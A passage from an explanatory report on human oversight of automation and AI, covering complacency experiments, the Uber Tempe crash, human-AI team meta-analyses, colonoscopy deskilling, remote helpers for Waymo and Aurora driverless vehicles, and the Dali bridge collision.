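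The experiment's 24 volunteers had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges. Software did most of the gauge monitoring. When a gauge drifted out of range, the software usually lit a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. If it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

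Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The software always caught 14 of them (87.5%) for some volunteers and 9 (56.25%) for others, and for the rest it alternated between these rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned that the software would miss some faults, which the volunteers would have to catch.

The volunteers whose software kept changing soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software stayed constant caught far fewer, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. Both groups had done equally well when they watched the gauges without help.

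The quality of the constant software made no significant difference to complacency. Volunteers whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes became as complacent as those whose software missed two. The researchers proposed that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine never changes. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

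The volunteers caught the faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the software did, so their complacency came largely from having other work to do. This does not contradict the half-hour limit on vigilance, which applies to displays where little happens. In the simulation, a gauge drifted about every 40 seconds. A night worker in a warehouse may face both problems, with a quiet screen and other jobs to finish.

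The software in the simulation failed far more often than automation does in most workplaces. Even the better software missed 12 faults an hour, about a million times the failure rate of a freezer controller that fails once in ten years. The volunteers also lost nothing if they missed a fault. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would do harm even with software over 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

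It does not follow that worse software would make the system safer by keeping people alert. Suppose that a complacent person catches 30% of the misses of the better software, and an alert person catches 80% of the misses of the worse software. Out of 16 faults, the two pairs catch

$$14 + 0.3 \times 2 = 14.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 9 + 0.8 \times 7 = 14.6.$$

All of the alert person's extra effort goes into making up for the worse machine.

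### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. It identified the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited another second before braking, a delay Uber had programmed to prevent needless emergency stops.

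The operator had been looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. The car was travelling at about 40 mph, or 18 metres per second. With hard braking at 7 m/s², it needed

$$\frac{18^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 23\ \text{metres}$$

to stop, a distance it covered in 1.3 seconds at full speed. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the operator had to notice Herzberg nearly 3 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

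The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked its recordings of operators. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, which removed a protection that did not depend on the operator's attention.

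The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. One crash cannot show how often such monitors fail. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the research on drivers as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on.

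### What happens as the machine does more

The Tempe operator had almost nothing to do until she suddenly had to take full control. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to find out whether people handle such takeovers worse when automation is greater. They counted automation as greater if it covered more of the four stages of control, from acquiring information to acting on it, or did more within a stage.

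For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if every step up in automation raised the measure, −1 if every step lowered it, and 0 if there was no overall upward or downward trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
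| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved routine work but made failures harder to handle. The trade-off was steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with automation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 must be based on very few results, since only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure.

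A rank correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so a cold-store owner cannot use it to estimate how many minutes a technician would lose. Most of the experiments also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the meta-analysis's selection of studies as reasonable. But they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

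If the pattern holds in a cold store, the owner should automate the measuring and analysis but leave the technician some of the decisions. That would keep the technician better prepared to handle a failure during the day. The store still needs an automatic cut-out for failures at night, when the building is empty.

### When a person has the final say over an AI

Much of the newer research is about people who receive an AI's advice and then decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

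People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the second result means that the average human-AI combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team in the meta-analysis found both patterns with the same experimental design:

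| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, which designers often suggest as a remedy, had no significant effect on average.

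These results measure ordinary performance, not protection against rare disasters, so they do not settle whether an AI needs a monitor. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, with 20 small errors and one that would poison customers. A person who stops the dangerous one but introduces ten new small errors lowers the accuracy from 97.9% to 97.0%, and is still well worth having. The experiments also varied widely and predate today's models. AI has improved so much since then that it is likely to make better decisions than people in more tasks, and the experiments found that giving a human the final say lowered performance in tasks where the AI was better.

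Newer studies in medicine have had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 92%. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had training in AI literacy, so general warnings that AI can be wrong are probably not enough.

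Supervision is harder still when a machine gets worse gradually. Tan and colleagues describe automation that becomes less reliable without alerting operators, who must infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. Bainbridge described a similar problem in ordinary control systems, which can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a freezer slowly leaks refrigerant, for example, its controller may run the compressor for longer and longer, holding the displayed temperature at −18 °C until the compressor can no longer keep up.

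### Whether people lose the skill they need

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark likely growths on the screen. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who are used to AI assistance perform colonoscopies without it. According to Sánchez, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI came into routine use, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

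But the study was observational. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

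| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The trial was not randomised, and some of the less experienced doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase.

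The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval for the odds ratio goes down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. The AI also did not help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Beginners might even gain from learning with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better on measures of quality. However, their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

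The AI only pointed things out, so all these doctors still handled the instrument and looked at the screen themselves. A warehouse clerk whose software has allocated all the stock for five years gets no practice at allocating it. Skill loss could therefore be worse in automated warehouses than in colonoscopy, though neither study can show by how much.

### Remedies for inattention and lost practice

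Giving the monitor a task can help, but only if the task requires thought. Many food businesses have staff write down fridge temperatures, but Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The daily check on an American pasteuriser is better designed because the operator has to compare two readings and act on the result.

Handing a task back and forth between person and machine is another way to keep people active. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with 24 volunteers in a study reported in 1992. Most of the volunteers did a task by hand for ten minutes, let software do it for ten minutes and then took it back. They performed better on some of their other tasks while the software was helping, and showed no lasting loss when they took the task back, though ten minutes is too short to lose a skill. While the software was in control, the volunteers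 reported noticing only 25–50% of the small deviations the experimenters had built into it.

An employer could also plant test failures, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the cockpit simulation, a varying failure rate kept people alert but a high constant rate did not, so tests should probably come at irregular intervals. Bainbridge advised against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. In a study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

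A planted test can avoid some of this if the employer reveals it immediately afterwards, so that staff do not blame the machine. The test should change only a copy of the display, not the food. Staff must respond to every warning as if it were real.

Tests also measure how reliably the person monitoring the system notices failures. If a controller fails once in ten years, its owner may never learn whether the night worker would notice. A weekly test gives the owner 52 results in a year.

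Shortening turns at the screen to fit the half-hour limit on vigilance is unlikely to be enough, because people in the cockpit simulation became complacent within about 20 minutes, in sessions of only half an hour. Two people taking turns through the night would also cost twice the €58,000 a year estimated earlier for one. An alarm costs less and is not affected by boredom.

To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impractical, having them practice on a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She also saw that the most reliable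 systems may need the most training because their operators get the least practice, which is a problem for companies that automated to save on staff.

The colonoscopy studies do not test her proposal, because none compared doctors who had regular practice without AI to doctors who did not. A food distributor could try the proposal cheaply by having one clerk allocate a few pallets by hand each day, with the software checking the result.

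Some remedies involve changing the machine. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the process they control for unusual behaviour. For the leaking freezer, an alarm on the compressor's running time could warn staff days before the temperature rose.

### Designing the job around the person

The remaining remedy is to design the monitor's job as carefully as the machine. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each.

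Many participants tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to check, which shows that making the job more pleasant does not always make it safer.

The participants wanted a clear idea of their responsibilities, some insight into how the AI worked, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designers. The workshops produced paper mock-ups, so it is unclear whether the designs would help people catch more mistakes.

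People often dislike having only a screen to watch. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. Running it manually may have been bad for production, but it would have kept the operators in practice.

A cold-store company might create a better job by combining several of these ideas. One technician could look after twenty stores monitored by alarms. During the day, the technician would investigate the three stores whose compressors had worked hardest, decide which coils needed an extra defrost and run one store by hand for an hour. When an alarm came at night, the technician would at least know the equipment. Each store would still need its hard-wired cut-out, because twenty stores must not all depend on the same person in an attack.

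### Whether to remove the person instead

The experiments could also support taking people out of the loop, which works in some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. It identified 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Bainbridge also accepted that a failure which does harm within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She argued that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot build such a response and the possible harm is unacceptable.

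The main reply is that the experiments show the weakness of one particular job, watching a machine do nearly everything. People can do much better in other roles. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI supported the people reading breast scans without reducing them to watching it. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two people read each scan without AI, and the work of reading the scans fell by 44%.

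Even without a monitor, an automated system usually needs people to repair it, set its limits and deal with whatever the designers missed. Technicians had to disconnect supermarket freezers by hand after attackers changed the settings, and Asahi's staff had to take orders by telephone. A company that dismisses everyone who understands the work may have nobody who can step in.

This reply is persuasive for work that allows people time to think, but the evidence for redesigned roles is limited. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work between person and AI in advance. On average, the combinations did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anywhere from harmful to very good.

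A company can also satisfy a rule on human oversight by appointing someone to watch a screen, without redesigning anything. The layers-of-protection calculation shows how little that may achieve. In the earlier example, a store with a separate cut-out and an alarm response that failed 1 time in 10 lost its stock once in 10,000 years. If a worker watching a screen replaces the alarm and misses half of the failures, the rate becomes

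$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.0005 \text{ a year},$$

or one loss in 2,000 years. An owner who has never tested the worker has no good reason to assume even that.

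## Driverless vehicles that call a remote human for help

When the software of a driverless taxi or truck meets a situation it cannot handle, the vehicle stops or sends a request to a person in an office, who may be helping many other vehicles. Unlike the operator in Tempe, this person does not have to watch an uneventful road for hours. But they must be free when a request arrives, and a single event can make hundreds of vehicles send requests at once.

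### What the vehicle does when it cannot go on

J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, provides the usual terms for driving automation, which it sorts into levels 0 to 5. A person must be ready to take over at level 3, while the system has to deal with its own failures at levels 4 and 5. The US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), also separates level 3 from level 4. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety*, the agency sees no need to revise its rules for trucks up to level 3, because a licensed driver must still sit behind the wheel.

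A level 4 vehicle that cannot finish its trip has to reach a *minimal risk condition*. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It is the road version of a safe state, though some risk remains.

The remaining risk depends on where the vehicle stops, and more serious faults tend to leave it in more dangerous places. A truck with one faulty sensor may be able to drive to the next exit and park. If it can steer for only a few more seconds, it can reach the hard shoulder. If the steering has failed, it can only brake and stop in its lane.

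Suppose a truck has stopped in its lane and a car approaches at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs

$$29 \times 1.5 + \frac{29^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 104\ \text{metres}$$

to stop. The driver must see the truck, and realise that it is not moving, from at least that far away. An emergency stop in a robot warehouse avoids this problem by halting all the robots together, but nobody can halt a motorway.

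### Answering a question or taking the wheel

J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, and the software still does all the steering and braking. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes in real time.

Remote driving depends heavily on the connection. If the video and the returning command take 0.2 seconds in total, a truck at 65 mph travels almost 6 metres before it responds. If the connection drops, a remotely driven truck loses its driver, while a vehicle that is waiting for advice can keep waiting. That vehicle can also reject advice that would make it hit something.

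Remote assistance also needs far fewer people than remote driving, because a remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time, while an assistant can respond to a request for help in seconds and go on to the next vehicle. Neither can do physical work on a vehicle, such as changing a tyre.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that videos showed several of the taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

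Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where American drivers take turns to cross. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that this is the right choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

This time the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars waited for a reply in streets that were already jammed. The city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home, and police and fire crews directed traffic at key junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Waymo then paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

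Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. It does not say how many requests for help the cars sent, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings.

A taxi stopped at a junction may be unlikely to crash, but it can still block a fire engine. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition in terms of crashes, so a vehicle can meet the definition while blocking an entire street. Hoodline (2025) reports that city officials sharply criticized the stalled cars.

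Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was introducing the change across its fleet. Waymo also promised to revise its confirmation checks and emergency procedures and to update its training for police and firefighters.

These changes address the failure that had just happened, but an earthquake could also put rubble on the roads and cut the mobile connection the cars use to ask for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

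### How many helpers a fleet needs

The average number of busy helpers is the number of vehicles, times the requests each one sends per hour, times the hours each request takes. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each sends one request every five hours, and a helper needs 30 seconds to answer. Then

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{30}{3{,}600} \approx 1.7$$

helpers are busy on average. With five on duty, standard queueing theory predicts that only about 3% of requests have to wait, for nine seconds on average. If the vehicles' problems are unrelated, 95% of hours bring between about 172 and 228 requests. A manager with a year of such data would reasonably conclude that five helpers are plenty.

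Now suppose that a power cut makes each vehicle send a request after every ten minutes of driving. To answer them all promptly, the company needs

$$1{,}000 \times 6 \times \frac{30}{3{,}600} = 50$$

busy helpers. The five on duty can answer ten requests a minute, but the fleet begins by sending 100 a minute. As vehicles stop to wait, they send no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly and eventually levels off.

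| Minutes after the power cut | Vehicles moving | Vehicles waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 650 | 350 |
| 10 | 430 | 570 |
| 20 | 220 | 780 |
| 30 | 145 | 855 |
| Eventually | 100 | 900 |

Eventually, the helpers answer ten vehicles a minute, and each vehicle drives for ten minutes before it needs help again, so only 100 are moving at any time. The other 900 each wait about an hour and a half. Even with 30 helpers, 400 vehicles would be waiting.

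The average is a poor guide because vehicles do not always have problems independently. A power cut, a snowstorm or a bad software update gives them all the same problem at once, as with the refrigeration contractor whose forty alarms go off at midnight. More data from normal days would make the estimate of 1.7 more precise but no more useful in a power cut.

The company could keep 50 helpers on duty all the time. At an assumed $30 an hour, the extra 45 would cost

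$$45 \times 8{,}760 \times 30 \approx \$11.8\ \text{million a year},$$

or nearly $12,000 per vehicle, to cover a few bad days. Calling in staff from home is cheaper, but most of the fleet would have stopped before they could log in.

A better plan is to start taking vehicles off the road as soon as the queue starts to grow. In the example, 50 requests would be waiting after little more than half a minute. If reaching that number automatically stopped new bookings and sent the vehicles to park, many could do so before they blocked a junction. Waymo gave a similar order in San Francisco, but only after the backlog had formed. The plan needs enough parking places that vehicles can reach without crossing another dark junction.

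### When a human check is worth the wait

A company can also reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote helpers. One helper could confirm that the traffic lights are out across a district, and every car there could use the answer. Waymo does something similar with information about power cuts.

Having a human confirm that a traffic light is dark adds much less safety in a power cut than on a normal day. Suppose that on a normal day one light in 10,000 is dark, and that a car's cameras mistake one working light in 10,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of the sun. About half of the car's reports of dark lights would then be wrong. If the car treats a junction with a working light as a four-way stop, it may drive through a red light, so the human check justifies a short delay.

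If a power cut makes a third of the lights dark, the chance that such a report is wrong falls to about

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.0001}{\tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.0002,$$

or 1 in 5,000. The cars send the most requests exactly when a human answer adds least.

A shared answer can also be wrong for every car at once. As electricity returns, traffic lights come back on at different times, and a car that relies on an outdated map may ignore a working red light. The map should let a car proceed without asking the remote human only when the car's own cameras also show that the light is out. For a fallen power line or a flooded road, the car should still stop and ask, because a mistake could kill someone and each place is different.

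### The observer in Aurora's trucks

The American company Aurora Innovation began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, rode in the back on the first trip, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas*.

Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which had built the trucks. Urmson said Paccar wanted this because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts ‘Observers’ Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks*. Paccar's stated concern was therefore the truck, not Aurora's software.

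Aurora did not think the observer was necessary. Its *Updating our driverless operations* cites 2.7 million tests and says the observer will not operate the truck, because the software remains responsible for all the driving, including pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports that the observer could intervene if needed. Both can be true, but the observer then has the awkward job of sitting within reach of the controls with no driving to do and deciding in an emergency whether to use them.

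Observers could also be on duty long enough to become complacent. Aurora has since added a route of about 1,000 miles, which takes nearly 17 hours at 60 mph. American truck drivers must rest after 11 hours of driving, but Aurora told Overdrive that this limit does not apply to observers because they do not drive (*Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, 2026).

On 22 July 2026, Aurora launched trucks, built by the manufacturer International, that need nobody in the cab. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), when a truck has a problem, the software pulls over to a safe place and resumes the trip when it can. If the truck needs hands-on help, for example after a tyre blowout, Aurora sends someone. On longer routes a roadside specialist may ride in the back seat, but does not watch the driving.

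A week later, Aurora had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them the new model, and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Paccar still did not plan to remove people from its own autonomous trucks. In October, Fung's *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (2026) described Aurora's driverless trucks in heavy traffic between Dallas and Houston. Kodiak, a competitor, plans to remove its observers on the same route by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026).

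### American rules on having a person aboard

For years, the main federal obstacle to driverless trucks was a rule that requires someone to get out and place warning devices, such as triangles, on the road when a truck stops on a highway. Reason (2026) calls the rule a de facto ban on driverless trucks. According to the Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act*, the Transportation Department has granted a temporary waiver that lets companies use cab-mounted beacons instead.

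A beacon on the cab starts working immediately, and nobody has to walk along a highway to set it up. But a warning triangle well behind the truck can alert drivers before they come round a bend, when they may not yet be able to see the beacon. A driverless truck should therefore avoid stopping just after a bend or the top of a hill where possible.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, would make the use of beacons permanent. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, which still left votes in the full House and the Senate. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) describes its main provisions for autonomous trucks:

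- The manufacturer must make a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It certifies its own compliance.
- The manufacturer of a level 4 or 5 truck normally takes on the driver's legal duties for the driving itself.
- Remote drivers and remote assistants must hold a commercial driving licence and work in the United States.
- Vehicles that carry hazardous materials, and those used mainly to transport children, must have a human operator on board.

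The licence requirement makes sense for remote drivers. It also gives assistants some understanding of what a truck can do, but would make extra people harder to find when requests surge.

Some members of Congress wanted to require a licensed human operator on board much more widely, and an amendment published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would eventually have done so. The bill, as Sidley describes it after the vote, requires one only for hazardous loads and children's transport.

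Regulators have moved slowly. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the Transportation Department published a national strategy on 3 September that changed no rules. FMCSA's proposal for how its safety rules should apply to driverless trucks was due in August but had not yet appeared. The agency is also working out how police and firefighters should deal with a truck with nobody in it, including how to switch off its driving system.

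States control licensing and traffic law, so the rules also depend on where the truck is. California banned tests of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026. It has since given Aurora and Kodiak permits that require a safety driver behind the wheel (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters, a union representing many truck drivers, sued in August to overturn the new rules. They argue that the state did not properly study the economic effects or the risk to other road users.

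### Whether someone should ride along

The unions have an interest in drivers' jobs, but TribLive reports that they and some experts also fear the danger that faulty technology, cyberattacks and sudden severe weather pose in vehicles that can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). A small remote team copes badly with a hazard that affects many trucks at once. With a person in each cab, every truck has someone to help, even if the mobile network fails.

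Companies reply that their vehicles already drive safely. Overdrive reports that by January 2026, Aurora had covered 250,000 miles without a collision that it attributed to its software. That is encouraging, but it is too little driving to judge the risk of fatal crashes, since heavy trucks in the United States are involved in one roughly every 60 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its trucks do no worse, Aurora would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 200 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, would take four and a half years to drive that far.

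Many of Aurora's early miles also had an observer in the cab, so they are weaker evidence about trucks with nobody aboard. Waymo has a much longer record of more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, but city taxis face different dangers from loaded trucks on a motorway.

The companies have a stronger case when they doubt the value of a human monitor, because people are bad at monitoring. But a person aboard can be useful without monitoring the truck. An attendant can sleep or read until the truck stops, then put out warning triangles, talk to the police or change a tyre. None of this requires a quick reaction, and the attendant is already there, while a technician might be two hours away.

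The main objection to an attendant is cost. On a 17-hour trip at $30 an hour, an attendant costs $510. If a truck needs hands-on help once in 100 trips, the company pays about $51,000 for each time the attendant is needed. Sending a technician would usually cost much less, so an attendant makes sense mainly where a long stop could be very harmful or a technician could not reach the truck.

The case for having a person on board is strongest for hazardous loads. After a crash, an attendant could tell firefighters what is in the tank. Sidley raises the objection that if driverless trucks prove safer, keeping them away from dangerous cargo could cause more crashes. The bill's requirement does not have to keep them away, because a person can be on board while the software drives. But the attendant may be hurt in the crash, so the truck should also send the cargo details to the emergency services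 automatically.

### A stopped load of food

McLane, a large American food distributor, uses Aurora's trucks between Dallas and Houston. McLane says the trucks carry perishable food for restaurant chains. Human drivers still make the local deliveries, according to FleetOwner's *McLane adopts Aurora driverless trucking for middle-mile freight efficiency*. In a pilot that began in 2023, the trucks delivered 1,400 loads, all on time.

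Humans supervised those loads, so they do not show how long a truck would wait for help with nobody aboard. Even with a perfect record over 1,400 loads, the true rate could be about one late load in 470. Truck Driver News' *McLane Now Adds Driverless Trucks* reports that the pilot grew to two round trips a day. At that volume, one in 470 would mean about three late loads a year.

Refrigerated food does not necessarily spoil when a delivery is late. Most long-distance refrigerated trailers have their own diesel cooling unit, which can run for days on a full tank after the truck stops. The food is at risk if the cooling unit also fails.

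Suppose that happens in Texas on a day when it is 35 °C outside. The trailer holds 10 tonnes of chilled food at 2 °C, and the customer rejects anything above 5 °C. Warming the food by one degree takes about 9.7 kWh. If 0.1 kW of heat leaks in for each degree of difference between outside and inside, the food warms by

$$\frac{0.1 \times (35 - 2)}{9.7} \approx 0.34\ \text{°C an hour}$$

and has about nine hours left. The boxes next to the walls have less.

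If the cooling is the only thing that has failed, the truck should usually keep going. It can cover the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston in about four hours, and pulling over would use up time before the cargo gets too warm. The driving software cannot make this choice without information about the cargo, so the trailer's temperature alarm should go to a person who can send the truck to the nearest cold store.

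If the truck has stopped as well, a helper might need half an hour to find the fault and send a technician. The technician might then need two hours to drive up to 120 miles and an hour for the repair:

$$0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5\ \text{hours} < 9\ \text{hours}.$$

The food survives the 3.5-hour repair, so an attendant would have saved only time. On a 1,000-mile trip, a driverless truck may deliver fresher food even with that delay, because a lone human driver would have to stop for a ten-hour rest.

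The result changes if many trucks stop together. Suppose a faulty update stops 20 tractors that power their trailers' cooling, and only four technicians are available. They repair the first four trucks after 3.5 hours and another four every two hours. The last two groups of four are ready after 9.5 and 11.5 hours, too late for chilled food.

If only 12 of the trucks carry chilled food, the technicians can save all of it by going to those trucks first, unless another truck is blocking a lane. To do so, they need an offline list of each truck's cargo. If each trailer had its own cooling unit, they would have days instead of hours.

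## The power failure on the container ship Dali

Early on 26 March 2024, the 300-metre container ship *Dali* lost electrical power twice while leaving Baltimore. It hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge and brought down much of it. A driverless truck can still brake when its power fails, but a container ship has no brakes, so it keeps moving and becomes hard to steer.

Six of the seven workers repairing the road died. The wreckage blocked all ship traffic into and out of the port. A limited channel opened on 21 May, and the main channel reopened on 10 June, 11 weeks after the accident. The replacement bridge will cost an estimated $4.3–5.2 billion and should open in late 2030. These figures and the times below come from the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report on the accident.

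| Time (a.m.) | Seconds after the first blackout | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:25:00 | 0 | Low-voltage power fails, and with it the steering; the ship is 975 metres from the bridge, moving at 8.9 knots |
| 1:25:08 | 8 | The main engine shuts down |
| 1:25:58 | 58 | The electrician restores low-voltage power |
| 1:25:59 | 59 | The senior pilot phones to have the bridge closed |
| 1:26:10 | 70 | The emergency generator connects |
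| 1:27:04 | 124 | Second blackout |
| 1:27:36 | 156 | The electrician restores low-voltage power again |
| 1:27:56 | 176 | The third engineer restarts the generators' fuel pump |
| 1:28:21 | 201 | Police stop traffic onto the bridge |
| 1:29:09 | 249 | The ship hits the pier at 6.4 knots |
| 1:29:22 | 262 | The pier collapses |

### How the ship got its power

Four diesel generators produced electricity at 6,600 volts. The ship had two transformers that could lower this to 440 volts, and it used one at a time and kept the other as a spare. Each transformer had an automatic switch, called a breaker, on either side that could disconnect it.

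The main engine, a separate diesel, turned the propeller. It could not run for long without electricity because it needed pumps for cooling water, fuel and lubricating oil. Most of these pumps ran on the low-voltage supply, as did the pumps that moved the rudder.

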